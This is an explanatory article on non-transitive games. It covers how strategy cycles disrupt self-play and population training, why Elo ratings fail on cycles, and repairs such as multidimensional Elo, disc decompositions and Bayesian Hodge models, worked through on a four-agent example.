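# Non-transitive games: how strategy cycles affect multi-agent training and how to rank the agents

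## What is a non-transitive game, and where do the cycles come from?

A non-transitive game is one in which wins can form a cycle, so that A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, rock beats scissors, scissors beats paper, and paper beats rock, so no sign is the strongest. Researchers find the same pattern when they train computer programs to play against one another. A program that keeps learning to beat its latest opponent can end up where it started, and a ranking that gives each program a single score cannot show who beats whom.

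### Agents, win rates and strength

An agent here is a fixed player, such as a trained neural network or a saved snapshot of one that is still learning. Researchers have a group of agents play one another many times and record the results in a win-rate matrix, where the entry in row i and column j is the probability that agent i beats agent j. If a draw counts as half a win, the entries for i against j and j against i add up to 1, and every agent scores 0.5 against itself. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, the row for rock is 0.5 against rock, 0 against paper and 1 against scissors.

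A game is transitive if each agent has a single strength value and the agent with the higher value is more likely to win in every pairing. Such a game cannot contain a cycle in which A usually beats B, B usually beats C, and C usually beats A, because A's value would have to be higher than B's, B's higher than C's, and C's higher than A's. *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues, 2019) uses a narrower definition. It calls a game transitive only if there is a rating function f such that φ(v, w) = f(v) − f(w), where φ(v, w) is the advantage of agent v over agent w, for instance the win probability minus 0.5. If the advantage is only an increasing function of that difference, the paper calls the game monotonic. The Elo ratings used in chess assume a monotonic game. Neither kind of game allows a cycle, so "transitive" covers both from here on.

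A cycle is a chain of agents in which each beats the next and the last beats the first, and a non-transitive game is one that contains at least one cycle. A non-transitive game usually has a transitive part as well. For example, three strong chess programs may beat one another in a cycle while all three beat every beginner. Balduzzi and colleagues reserve the name "cyclic game" for the extreme case in which every agent's advantages and disadvantages cancel out over the whole set of opponents. Rock-paper-scissors is one of the few games that meet this definition.

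### Choosing an agent as a move

A trained agent is a whole way of playing, but game theory can treat it as a single move, like rock. It does this with a meta-game, also called an empirical game, in which a player's move is to choose an agent and the payoff is that agent's measured result. *α-Rank* (Omidshafiei, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go. Its developers could build variants from different parts, such as a network that proposes moves or a network that judges positions. Each player in the meta-game picks a variant, the variants play many full games of Go, and the win rate is the payoff.

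A best response is the strategy that does best against a given opponent, as paper does against rock. A mixed strategy is a rule for choosing at random, such as "each sign a third of the time". Suppose an opponent shows rock half the time and the other two signs a quarter of the time each, and a win scores 1, a tie 0 and a loss −1. Paper then wins half the rounds, ties a quarter and loses a quarter, for an average gain of 0.25 a round. Against an opponent who mixes the three signs equally, every strategy averages zero, so none can exploit that opponent.

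If both players mix equally, they are in a Nash equilibrium, which is a choice of strategies, possibly mixed, from which no player gains by changing alone. Ding (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, states the condition for two-player zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss. Let R(μ, ν) be the first player's average payoff when they use μ and the opponent uses ν. The pair (μ\*, ν\*) is an equilibrium if R(μ, ν\*) ≤ R(μ\*, ν\*) ≤ R(μ\*, ν) for every alternative μ and ν. The left inequality means the first player cannot raise the payoff alone, and the right one means the opponent cannot lower it alone. Balduzzi and colleagues treat the equilibrium mixture as a loose replacement for a best agent in games that have none.

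The simplest way to find opponents for a learning agent is self-play, which means training the agent against the current copy of itself. Balduzzi and colleagues point out that self-play assumes an agent that beats its predecessor also beats all the earlier ones. This assumption fails when strategies form a cycle. In rock-paper-scissors, a learner that starts with rock moves to paper, then to scissors, then back to rock, even though every step is a real improvement against its current opponent.

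Population-based training instead trains new agents against a maintained set of opponents. (The name also refers, more narrowly, to a technique that evolves the hyperparameters of many networks at once, which are settings such as the learning rate.) A population alone does not remove the difficulty. *Governing Strategic Dynamics* (Shi, Xie and Li, 2025) describes how an agent's measured quality, and even its rank among its peers, can change drastically while the agent stays the same, because the opposing population has drifted. A strong strategy can look weak if it is measured at a bad point in the cycle.

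### Four agents

In a small example of the ranking problem, agents A, B and C form a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. A fourth agent, D, beats A and loses to both B and C. The favorite in each pairing wins with probability 0.9.

| Probability that the row agent beats the column agent | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| **B** | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
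| **C** | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| **D** | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

D has the same results as C against A and B, and it loses to C, so there is a good case for placing D below C. The rest of the ranking is harder. Averaged over their three opponents, B and C each win 63 per cent of their games and A and D each win 37 per cent, yet A beats B nine times in ten. D is also part of a cycle, since A beats B, B beats D and D beats A. The averages also depend on which agents are in the field. If most were copies of B, A would look nearly unbeatable. Later sections rank these four agents by each of the main methods, which produce different rankings.

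### Where cycles among agents come from

Rock-paper-scissors has cycles because the players move simultaneously. If one player could see the other's sign first, the best strategy would be to show whatever beats it, which would win every round. Without seeing the other's sign, neither player can use that rule. Every fixed choice has a counter, which has its own counter, and with only three signs this chain soon returns to its start.

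Hidden information has a similar effect even when players take turns. *Principal Trade-off Analysis* (Strang, Sewell and colleagues, 2022) shows this with Kuhn poker, a small two-player game in which each player holds one card, usually from a deck of three, and there is a single round of betting. A bet may mean a strong card or a bluff. A player who often bluffs profits from a trusting opponent who folds. A suspicious opponent who calls the bets exploits the bluffer, and an honest player who bets only on strong cards exploits the suspicious one. Being trusting works well against the honest player, which completes a cycle of four strategies.

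Strang and colleagues found these styles by sampling random variants of a trained agent, playing them against one another, and using their method to split the table of results into separate cyclic trade-offs. With three cards, two four-way cycles of this kind accounted for 49 and 30 per cent of the pattern of results. Those shares are high partly because all the sampled agents were close to the equilibrium. None made plain blunders such as folding the highest card, so they differed little in overall skill.

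Cycles also arise when players must divide a limited resource among several fronts. The standard model is Colonel Blotto, which Émile Borel first formulated in 1921. Its name comes from a memorandum for the US Air Force by Gross and Wagner (1950), *A Continuous Colonel Blotto Game*, in which Blotto and an enemy simultaneously attack a set of hills. In the version that Strang and colleagues analyse, each side splits 75 troops among three zones. The larger force in each zone takes it, and the side with more zones wins. An even split of (25, 25, 25) loses to (38, 37, 0), which takes the first two zones. That split loses to (70, 0, 5), which takes the first and third. But (70, 0, 5) loses to the even split, which takes the second and third.

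A Blotto player who knows the opponent's split can generally beat it by copying it, then moving all the troops from the zone with the most troops to the other zones. The copy loses that zone badly and wins the others narrowly. This method or a similar one beats every fixed split, except in degenerate cases such as a game with only two zones. Paarporn and Marden (2026) conclude in *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma* that a player has to randomise, because an adversary who can anticipate a fixed allocation can exploit it. They apply the model to defenders of computer networks, rival election campaigns and firms that advertise in several regions.

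Cycles can also form among chess programs, even though chess has no hidden information and the players take turns. In theory, there is a way of playing chess that no opponent can outscore over a pair of games with colours reversed. Real agents fall short of it in different ways, so one program's habits may exploit a second program's weakness but leave the first open to a third. Game designers sometimes build in such counters deliberately. In Pokémon, a video game of battling creatures, water types have the edge over fire, fire over grass, and grass over water. Strang and colleagues applied their method to battle results for 735 of the creatures and found both a clear ordering by strength and cycles. The largest component was transitive and followed speed, with fast creatures mostly beating slow ones. The next component sorted the creatures by type, with several rock-paper-scissors cycles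 among the types.

### Cycles of profitable switches

Every cycle so far consists of agents that beat one another. Game theorists also study cycles of strategy profiles, which don't require one agent to beat another. A strategy profile lists one strategy for each player. At each step in the cycle, one player gains by changing strategy while the others keep theirs, and the steps eventually lead back to the starting profile.

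The simplest example is matching pennies. Two players, Even and Odd, each lay down a coin, heads or tails, without seeing the other's. Even wins both coins if they match, and Odd wins both if they differ. Suppose both start with heads. Odd is losing a coin and would win one with tails, so Odd switches. Even is now losing and switches to tails as well. Odd then goes back to heads, Even follows, and after four switches both coins are heads again. Each switch turns a loss of one coin into a gain of one. Whatever the coins show, one player has a reason to switch, so the only equilibrium is mixed, with each player showing heads half the time.

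We can't meaningfully ask whether heads beats tails here, because Even and Odd have different roles, and heads is good for Even exactly when it is bad for Odd. A cycle among agents, however, always produces a cycle of switches. Suppose two players choose among the four agents above, starting with A against B. The player with B does better by switching to C, which beats A. The player with A then does better by switching to B, which beats C. After six such switches, the players are back at A against B. Each switch raises the switching player's chance of winning from 0.1 to 0.9.

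The pattern of matching pennies also appears in many larger games. In *The graph structure of two-player games*, Biggar and Shames (2022) draw profitable switches as arrows between profiles, which a ranking method described later also uses. They repeatedly remove any strategy that is worse than some other strategy whatever the opponent does, until no such strategies remain. If more than one profile is left, every remaining strategy is part of a two-by-two piece of the game whose arrows match either matching pennies or a coordination game, in which both players want to make the same choice and can settle on either option.

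Potential games rule out cycles of profitable switches, much as a strength value rules out cycles among agents. A game is a potential game if one can assign a number to every profile so that, whenever one player switches, the number changes by exactly as much as that player's payoff. A profitable switch always raises the number, so no series of profitable switches can return to its start. *Flows and Decompositions of Games* (Candogan, Menache and colleagues, 2010) defines harmonic games as the opposite extreme, with matching pennies and rock-paper-scissors as examples. *A geometric decomposition of finite games* (2024) describes incentives as aligned in potential games, which have no best-response cycles, and anti-aligned in harmonic games, which have best-response paths that never end.

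Neither definition mentions the number of players or requires that gains and losses sum to zero. Candogan and colleagues give an example with three drivers who each choose between two roads. One driver, here called the loner, loses 2 for every other driver on the same road. The runner loses 1 if the chaser is on the same road, and the chaser gains 1. If all three start on the north road, their payoffs allow this loop:

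| Who switches | To which road | Payoff before | Payoff after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loner | South | −4 | 0 |
| Runner | South | −1 | 0 |
| Chaser | South | 0 | +1 |
| Loner | North | −4 | 0 |
| Runner | North | −1 | 0 |
| Chaser | North | 0 | +1 |

After six switches all three are back on the north road, and each switch benefited the driver who made it. On their own, the runner and the chaser play a form of matching pennies, which loops after four switches. The loner makes longer loops possible, because the loner's better road depends on where both of the others are. If they are on the same road, the other road is better for the loner by 4. If they have split up, the two roads are equally bad.

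The same holds for games with more players and more strategies. Each additional player multiplies the situations in which a choice may turn from better to worse, so there are more ways for a cycle to form. Cycles are still not inevitable. Drivers who only want to avoid traffic play a potential game, no matter how many of them there are. But with more than two players, a table of pairwise win rates is no longer enough to tell whether a game has cycles. If each player chooses among four agents, two players can form 16 profiles and three players can form 64, and one player's best choice may differ with every combination of the other two players' choices.

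## Why does an Elo rating fail on a cycle, and can it be repaired?

Elo gives each agent one number and predicts the result of a game from the difference between the two agents' numbers. No set of such numbers can correctly predict who wins every matchup in a cycle, but Elo still produces ratings for those agents, and nothing in the ratings reveals the problem. Researchers have proposed several repairs, most of which give each agent more than one number.

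### How Elo ratings work

Arpad Elo published his rating system for chess in 1961. If agents i and j have ratings rᵢ and rⱼ, the predicted probability that i beats j is

p̂ᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + 10^((rⱼ − rᵢ)/400)).

Two agents with equal ratings each have an expected score of 0.5, and a 400-point lead gives odds of ten to one, or an expected score of about 0.91. Only rating differences matter, so adding 100 points to every agent's rating leaves the expected scores unchanged.

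Lin and Wu (2025), in *Online Learning of Counter Categories and Ratings in PvP Games*, derive this formula from the older Bradley-Terry model. In that model, each agent has a positive strength γ, and i beats j with probability γᵢ/(γᵢ + γⱼ). Setting γ = 10^(r/400) gives the Elo formula. Bradley and Terry formulated the model in 1952, but Zermelo had introduced it in 1929 (*Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs*, 2026).

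After each game, the ratings change according to how surprising the result was:

rᵢ ← rᵢ + K(S − p̂ᵢⱼ).

Here S is 1 if i won, 0.5 if it drew and 0 if it lost, and K is a constant such as 16 or 32. Agent j loses as many points as i gains. With K = 32, beating an equal opponent earns 16 points, while beating one rated 400 points lower earns about 3. Tang, Wang and Jin (2025), in *Is Elo Rating Reliable?*, treat the rule as a form of online gradient descent, where each game moves the two ratings a small step towards values that would have predicted the result better. On this reading, the rule can be useful even if no agent has a true rating.

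Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018), in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, worked out where the ratings settle if every pair plays equally often. They stop moving, on average, when each agent's predicted win probabilities add up to the same total as its real ones:

Σⱼ p̂ᵢⱼ = Σⱼ pᵢⱼ for every agent i.

Elo ratings depend only on the row sums of the win-rate matrix, which are each agent's win rates added up across opponents. Many different matrices have the same row sums and so give the same ratings. In rock-paper-scissors the three row sums are equal, so Elo gives the three signs equal ratings and predicts an even contest between any two of them, although one always wins.

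If an agent has beaten every opponent it has faced, its rating never settles at a finite value, because a higher rating always fits its record better (*Recent advances in the Bradley--Terry Model*, 2026).

### The four agents, with and without a clone

In the four-agent example, A beats B, B beats C, C beats A, D beats A, and B and C each beat D, always with probability 0.9. The row sums are 2.4 for B and C and 1.6 for A and D, counting 0.5 for each agent against itself. Agents with equal row sums get equal ratings, so the only unknown is x, the predicted chance that B beats A or D. B's predicted score is 0.5 against itself, 0.5 against C, and x against each of A and D, for a row sum of 1 + 2x. Setting this equal to 2.4 gives x = 0.7, which corresponds to a rating lead of 400 × log₁₀(0.7/0.3) = 147 points over A and D.

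Elo therefore puts B and C level in first place, 147 points above A and D. It gives B a 70 per cent chance against A, when the true figure is 10 per cent. More games would not correct this, because B's errors against different opponents cancel:

| B's opponent | True chance that B wins | Elo's prediction | B's average change per game (K = 32) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.7 | −19.2 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.5 | +12.8 |
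| D | 0.9 | 0.7 | +6.4 |

Adding a clone of A, which plays exactly as A does and so wins half its games against A, changes the ratings even though no agent has changed how it plays. Fitting the ratings again puts C alone in first place, 119 points above B and D, which are 58 points above the two copies of A. B has fallen from joint first to level with D, an agent it beats nine times in ten. The ratings shift because the clone gives C and D another opponent they usually beat, and B another it usually loses to.

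Balduzzi and colleagues warned in 2018 that copies of a weak opponent can inflate an agent's rating in this way. This can harm training, because researchers may use Elo ratings to decide which agents to keep, and many snapshots of one agent may play almost identically. Partly to remove this effect, Balduzzi and colleagues proposed Nash averaging, which ranks agents by an equilibrium of the meta-game. *Deviation Ratings* (2025) also lists sensitivity to clones among Elo's drawbacks, but notes that Elo remains popular for measuring game-playing agents and ranking language models.

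### Who plays whom

Uneven matchmaking can distort the ratings even without clones. In a pool of only A, B and C, any of the three can rank first, depending on which pair never meets. If A and C never meet, Elo can match the other two results exactly by rating A 382 points above B and B 382 points above C. This puts A first and C last, although C would beat A nine times in ten. If A and B never meet, B comes first and A last. If B and C never meet, C comes first and B last.

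Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan (2024) prove a general version of this in *Elo Ratings in the Presense of Intransitivity*. If Elo's formula cannot reproduce the true win rates exactly, at least two schedules lead to different final ratings. As in the example, they consider schedules with just enough pairings to connect all the agents, so that each agent's rating follows from a single chain of results, and compare two chains that give different ratings.

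Hamilton and colleagues also prove that exactly one set of final ratings exists for any fixed schedule that connects all the agents, so the ratings look stable as long as the schedule stays the same. They call the set of all attainable final ratings the "Elotope" of a game. It is a single point if Elo's model holds, and it spreads out as the cyclic part of the game grows. Many online games pair players whose ratings are close, so the schedule changes whenever the ratings do. Hamilton and colleagues think this explains why other researchers have seen ratings fail to converge under such matchmaking.

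### Splitting results into a transitive and a cyclic part

The mathematics is simpler with log-odds than with probabilities. The log-odds of i beating j are ln(pᵢⱼ/pⱼᵢ), which is 0 for an even contest, 2.20 for a 90 per cent chance and −2.20 for a 10 per cent chance. Under Elo's formula, the log-odds equal the rating difference divided by about 174. If i leads j by 100 points and j leads k by 50, then i leads k by 150, so the log-odds of i beating k are the log-odds of i beating j plus those of j beating k.

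This gives an exact test. Balduzzi and colleagues proved in 2018 that some set of Elo ratings reproduces a win-rate matrix if and only if the log-odds sum to zero round every triple of agents:

ln(pᵢⱼ/pⱼᵢ) + ln(pⱼₖ/pₖⱼ) + ln(pₖᵢ/pᵢₖ) = 0.

Around the cycle of A, B and C, the sum is 3 × 2.20 = 6.59. B, C and D also fail the test, although they form no cycle, because Elo requires the log-odds to add up. B beats C and C beats D, so Elo's formula requires B to beat D with log-odds of 4.39, or 98.8 per cent of the time, but B actually wins 90 per cent of the time.

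A Hodge decomposition splits the log-odds of each pairing into a transitive part, which ratings can express, and a cyclic part, which they can't. Each agent's rating is the average of its log-odds against all the agents, counting 0 against itself. The transitive part of a pairing is the difference between the two agents' ratings, and the cyclic part is the remainder. Each agent's cyclic parts sum to zero across its opponents. The two parts are orthogonal, so their squared sizes, summed over all pairings, add up to the squared size of the original log-odds.

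For the four agents, the ratings are +0.55 for B and C and −0.55 for A and D. Each pairing then splits as follows:

| Winner and loser | Log-odds | Transitive part | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 2.20 | −1.10 | 3.30 |
| B over C | 2.20 | 0 | 2.20 |
| C over A | 2.20 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| B over D | 2.20 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| C over D | 2.20 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| D over A | 2.20 | 0 | 2.20 |

The squares in the transitive column add up to one sixth of the total, and those in the cyclic column make up the other five sixths. Hamilton and colleagues combine the two sizes into one measure of intransitivity:

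(1 + size of the cyclic part) / (1 + size of the transitive part).

Size here means the square root of the sum of the squared entries in the whole matrix, which counts each pairing twice. A value above 1 means the cyclic part is larger. (The paper's sentence introducing the measure inverts the ratio, but its formula and interpretation agree with each other.) The four agents score about 1.9. Hamilton and colleagues tested the measure on simulated rock-paper-scissors players. It rose as three players each came to favour a different sign, and it never exceeded 1 when the players could choose only rock or scissors.

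Averaging the log-odds puts B and C 1.10 units above A and D, which is 191 Elo points, while the Elo fit gave 147. The gaps differ because averaging matches each agent's total log-odds, whereas the Elo fit matches its total wins. Against its three opponents, B has two wins and one loss of equal size, which gives it net log-odds of 2.20 and a record 0.4 wins above even. Averaging splits the 2.20 equally between the two lower-rated agents, A and D, so B is rated 1.10 above each. Log-odds of 1.10 mean a 75 per cent chance of winning, so B would be 0.25 wins above even against each of them, or 0.5 in total. That is more than B's actual 0.4, so the Elo fit needs a smaller gap to match it.

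This happens because the curve from log-odds to probability flattens towards its ends, so one large advantage wins fewer extra games than two advantages of half the size. Balduzzi and colleagues describe Elo as "essentially" an average of log-odds. Elo and the average of log-odds agree exactly if Elo's model holds, but they can differ in a game with cycles, as they do here.

### The disc game and multidimensional Elo

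A rating can't express the cyclic part, but a pair of coordinates often can. Balduzzi and colleagues defined the disc game in their 2019 paper on open-ended learning. Each agent is a point in a disc, and the advantage of agent v = (v₁, v₂) over agent w = (w₁, w₂) is

v₁w₂ − v₂w₁.

The advantage of v over w is the product of the two points' distances from the centre and the sine of the angle from v to w. An agent therefore beats every agent less than half a turn ahead of it, counter-clockwise, and loses to every agent less than half a turn behind it. Three points spaced evenly round a circle form a cycle like rock-paper-scissors. If the advantages are log-odds and the circle has a radius of 1.59, each point beats the next with probability 0.9. Points nearer the centre have smaller advantages and disadvantages against every opponent. A learner that trains by self-play on this game can circle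 the disc forever as it learns to beat its own last position.

Any cyclic part is a sum of disc games, in the same way that a complicated sound is a sum of pure tones. The mathematical tool for finding them is the Schur decomposition, and often a few disc games capture most of the pattern. Multidimensional Elo, or mElo, which Balduzzi and colleagues introduced in 2018, uses this fact. Each agent has an ordinary rating r and one or more pairs of coordinates. With a single pair (a, b), the prediction is

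p̂ᵢⱼ = σ(rᵢ − rⱼ + aᵢbⱼ − bᵢaⱼ),

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) converts log-odds back into a probability. The coordinates must sum to zero over all the agents, since otherwise they could take over the job of the ratings. Like ordinary Elo, mElo can update its numbers after every game.

The coordinates help because their effect depends on the opponent. If each agent's skills were instead added up with fixed weights, the total would be a single number, and the method would reduce to ordinary Elo.

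With one pair of coordinates per agent, mElo can predict all six pairings exactly. One solution places A at (1, 0), B at (1, 3), C at (−1, −1) and D at (−1, −2), with each unit of advantage worth 1.10 in log-odds. A's advantage over B is then 1 × 3 − 0 × 1 = 3 units, or 3.30. Subtracting B's rating lead of 1.10 leaves 2.20, which gives A the correct 90 per cent chance of winning. (Balduzzi and colleagues also require the coordinates to be orthogonal to the ratings, which these are not.) The coordinates improve the predictions but don't change the ranking, which still comes from the ratings alone and puts B and C level with each other, above A and D.

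Balduzzi and colleagues tested mElo in 2018 on published results for eight Go programs (seven versions of AlphaGo and a rival program, Zen). They measured the error as the square root of the summed squared differences between predicted and observed win rates. The error was 0.85 for Elo and 0.35 for mElo with one pair of coordinates. Three of the programs formed a cycle: a version of AlphaGo that used only its value network (which judges positions), a version that used only its policy network (which proposes moves), and Zen.

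| Winner and loser | Observed win rate | Elo | mElo |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo (value network) over AlphaGo (policy network) | 0.70 | 0.41 | 0.72 |
| AlphaGo (policy network) over Zen | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.98 |
| Zen over AlphaGo (value network) | 0.60 | 0.42 | 0.55 |

Elo picked the wrong favourite in two of the three pairings, and mElo picked the right one in all three. The comparison somewhat favours mElo, because it used three numbers per program, or 24 in all, to describe 28 pairings and was bound to fit more closely than Elo. A harder test would be to predict pairings that were not used in the fit.

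### Can Elo misorder agents that have no cycle?

*On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive* (Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel, 2023) shows that Elo can rank agents in the wrong order even when there is no cycle. In the paper's example, player 1 narrowly beats both others, while player 2 beats player 3 by a wide margin. Suppose the narrow wins have probability 0.6 and the wide one 0.9. The correct order is 1, 2, 3, but in one game against each opponent, player 1 averages 1.2 wins and player 2 averages 1.3, so Elo rates player 2 higher. It gives player 1 a 46 per cent chance of beating player 2, when the true chance is 60 per cent.

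Their remedy, the disc decomposition, drops the separate rating. It finds the disc game that best fits the log-odds directly, then the best disc game to add to it, and so on. Bertrand and colleagues prove that a disc game is either transitive or fully cyclic, meaning that one cycle runs through all the agents. The game is cyclic if the centre of the disc lies inside the smallest convex shape that encloses all the points, and transitive if it lies outside. They also prove that at most one disc game in the decomposition is transitive.

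When the main disc game is transitive, its two coordinates have a natural interpretation. One can rewrite the prediction as

p̂ᵢⱼ = σ(cᵢcⱼ(sᵢ − sⱼ)),

where s is an agent's strength and c, which is always positive, is its consistency. A consistent agent reliably beats weaker agents and reliably loses to stronger ones. An inconsistent agent has closer games with everyone. In the three-player example, player 1 can be the strongest but inconsistent, which accounts for two narrow wins and restores the right order.

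The main disc game places all four agents on one circle, with B at 0 degrees, C at 90, D at 135 and A at 225. It accounts for 97 per cent of the squared log-odds and predicts the right favourite in all six pairings, though it gives win probabilities of 87 or 93 per cent instead of 90. The circle's centre lies inside the shape that the four points form, so the game is cyclic and the method does not rank the agents. This fits the results, since A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A.

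Vadori and Savani (2023), in *Ordinal Potential-based Player Rating*, argue that Elo itself can recover the order if one first transforms the results. They express each result as an advantage x = 2p − 1, where p is the win probability, so x lies between −1 and 1. They then apply tanh(βx)/β, which makes all wins nearly the same size when β is large. Finally, they compute Elo ratings from the transformed results and reverse the transformation to get predictions.

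The three-player example shows why this works. Player 1 has an advantage of 0.2 over each of the other two, and player 2 has an advantage of 0.8 over player 3. Elo misorders the first two players whenever the larger advantage is more than three times the smaller one, and here it is four times as large. With β = 10, the advantages of 0.2 and 0.8 become 0.096 and 0.100, and player 1 moves ahead of player 2. Once all wins count almost equally, a rating depends mainly on how many opponents an agent beats, and without cycles or ties that number gives the correct order. Vadori and Savani prove that a large enough β always preserves the order of a transitive game with no ties.

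Vadori and Savani also apply the objection to the repairs. The transitive component of a disc decomposition can rank agents in the wrong order, and so can the rating part of mElo. In rare cases, a perfectly transitive game splits into two cyclic disc games. Both methods try to match the size of every advantage, but neither guarantees that its sign will be right. Vadori and Savani instead train a neural network that gives priority to picking the right favourite. It gives all the members of a cycle the same rating, so the four agents would tie.

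Elo can fail even on a transitive game, but compressing the advantages fixes this and still gives each agent a single rating. Compression can't fix the failure on a cycle, because it never changes who beats whom.

### Do the repaired ratings predict better?

Bertrand and colleagues held out a fifth of the pairings in each table and tested how well each method predicted them. On an artificial disc game, the mean squared error of the predicted probabilities was 0.079 for Elo, 0.0046 for mElo with one pair of coordinates and almost zero for the disc decomposition. On an even mixture of an Elo game and a disc game, Elo's error was 0.036, while mElo and the disc decomposition with one disc game both had errors near 0.034. Adding a second disc game cut the decomposition's error to 0.0025. On results from agents playing a range of real games, the disc decomposition had a lower average error than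 mElo and used fewer parameters. The gains were greatest in games that researchers consider cyclic, such as Blotto and Kuhn poker.

Vadori and Savani counted how often each method picked the right favourite in tables of 50 to 100 agents. All methods except Elo used three disc components:

| Game | Elo | mElo | Disc components alone | Vadori and Savani |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blotto (5 troops, 3 zones) | 71% | 99% | 99% | 99% |
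| Kuhn poker | 81% | 91% | 92% | 96% |
| Go on a 4×4 board | 84% | 93% | 93% | 97% |
| AlphaStar (StarCraft II) | 86% | 92% | 92% | 95% |
| Tic-tac-toe | 93% | 96% | 96% | 98% |

Most of the improvement comes from allowing cycles at all, and the choice among the repairs matters less.

These tests used tables whose entries were already win rates. Records of human games are much sparser, yet Elo does surprisingly well on them. Tang and colleagues examined eight sets of real results, covering chess, Go, tennis, Scrabble, StarCraft, Hearthstone, the board game Renju and comparisons of language models. A statistical test rejected the Bradley–Terry model on all eight. This does not by itself prove that those games contain cycles, because a transitive game whose advantages are not additive would also fail the test. When each method predicted every game from the earlier ones, plain Elo still had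 a lower loss than a version of mElo on five of the eight.

Tang and colleagues attribute Elo's success to scarce data. A method with more numbers per player can eventually describe the game better, but it makes more mistakes while it learns them. The StarCraft players had about 39 games each, and Elo's loss was 0.571 against 0.583 for the multidimensional version. The Hearthstone data covered only 27 decks with over 4,600 games each, and the multidimensional version did better, with a loss of 0.685 against Elo's 0.690. Always predicting 50 per cent would score 0.693, so neither method predicted single Hearthstone games much better than guessing. Tang and colleagues confirmed the pattern in simulations, where the more complex methods won once each player had enough games. Researchers who compare trained agents can often run thousands of games for every pair, which favours the repairs.

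A cheaper repair is to estimate cycles between types of player instead of between individuals. Lin and Wu's method, Elo-RCC, keeps an ordinary Elo rating for every player and adds a small number of "counter categories", such as the rock, paper and scissors of a particular game. A table records how much each category over- or underperforms against each other category, relative to what the ratings predict. After every game, the method

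- updates the two ratings in the usual way;
- draws a category for each player from its current guesses and adjusts the table entry for that pair of categories by part of the prediction error;
- shifts each player's guesses towards the category whose row in the table best matches the player's own record.

The number of table entries depends on the number of categories, which is usually far smaller than the number of players. Lin and Wu tested the method on rock-paper-scissors, an artificial team game, 1.3 million matches between civilisations in Age of Empires II, and 10 million between Hearthstone decks. They report that it did best among the methods that update after each game, and about as well as an earlier neural-network method that needs the whole dataset in advance. The categories are also easier to explain to players than a set of coordinates. However, two players in the same category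 share all their counters, so the method misses any cycle within a category.

### Estimating cycles with uncertainty

With few games, an apparent cycle may be due to chance. If A, B and C are equally strong and each pair plays once, the results will form a cycle a quarter of the time. None of the methods above measures how sure we should be that a cycle exists.

*The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley–Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (Okahara, Nakagawa and Sugasawa, 2026) builds the Hodge decomposition into a statistical model. The log-odds of one agent beating another are the sum of a transitive part, a cyclic part and the effects of known attributes, such as the sex of two fighting animals. The model starts by assuming that most of the cyclic terms are close to zero, but lets individual terms grow large if the data strongly support them. It produces a range of plausible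 values for every term and a probability that the agents have a consistent order.

In simulations with ten competitors and 20 games per pair, a plain Bradley–Terry model was overconfident. Its 95 per cent intervals contained the true log-odds only 36 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for the new model.

Okahara and colleagues then applied the model to 10,693 fights among ten canaries, recorded in 1936 and 1937. About 57 per cent of the squared log-odds were transitive and 43 per cent cyclic. Males generally dominated females, but females tended slightly to dominate their own mates. Sex and mating explained most of the hierarchy but only about a third of the cyclic part. Every sample from the fitted model contained a violation of transitivity, which is very strong evidence for cycles. Under a strict limit on false claims, the model gave no overall ranking, only the individual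 pairings that met the limit, including a cycle of three birds.

The results were less certain for a second dataset, of 503 encounters among nine guanacos. The model's estimated probability of a consistent order was 63 per cent. The only adult male ranked last with high confidence, but there was little evidence for the finer distinctions among the females.

The method is practical only for small groups. Ten competitors have 36 independent cyclic terms, but 100 have 4,851, and the amount of computation rises steeply with that number. The method also needs results for every pair. If two competitors have never met, it extrapolates their result from the rest of the table.

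## How much of a real game is cyclic?

The cyclic share of a win-rate matrix depends on which agents are in it. Chess beginners lose to masters whatever their style, so a matrix that mixes the two looks mostly transitive. Evenly matched players leave more room for one style to counter another. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) proposed that there are few cycles among the weakest strategies, many in the middle, and few again among the strongest.

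The game is pictured as a toy spinning top, whose height represents skill and whose width represents the number of cycles at each skill level. Czarnecki and colleagues argue that people enjoy a game only if practice lets them beat less practised players, which requires a strong transitive part. People also want several styles that work, which creates cycles among players of similar skill. The researchers expect style to matter less as players improve, so the shape narrows towards the top. It also narrows towards the bottom, because few strategies are so bad that they lose to all the others.

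### Cycles of astronomical length

The paper's main theorem concerns the wide middle. In the paper, a game is n-bit communicative if each player can send the other n bits of information through moves alone while a win and a loss are both still possible. The theorem is that, for any consistent table of wins, draws and losses among 2ⁿ strategies (rounded down to a whole number), such a game contains strategies that produce exactly those results.

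The proof gives each strategy an identity number, which it encodes in its opening moves. After decoding each other's numbers, both strategies look up the pair in the table and play out the prescribed result, with the designated loser losing on purpose. If wins in the four-agent example were certain, two-bit numbers would be enough to reproduce it. A would open with the moves for 00, B with 01, C with 10 and D with 11. When A met B, the table would prescribe a win for A, so B would lose deliberately. To create a long cycle, the table can have each strategy beat all the earlier ones, except that the last loses to the first.

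Rock-paper-scissors is 0-bit communicative, because its only move settles the result. Tic-tac-toe is 5.58-bit communicative, and 2 to the power 5.58 is about 47.8, so its strategies can reproduce any 47-by-47 payoff table. For Go, Czarnecki and colleagues divide the board into two halves of 180 points and leave the centre empty. Each player fills one half and encodes a message in the order of the stones. The 180! possible orders can encode at least 1,000 bits. The full board looks the same whatever the order, and the designated loser can then resign. Go therefore contains a cycle of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies.

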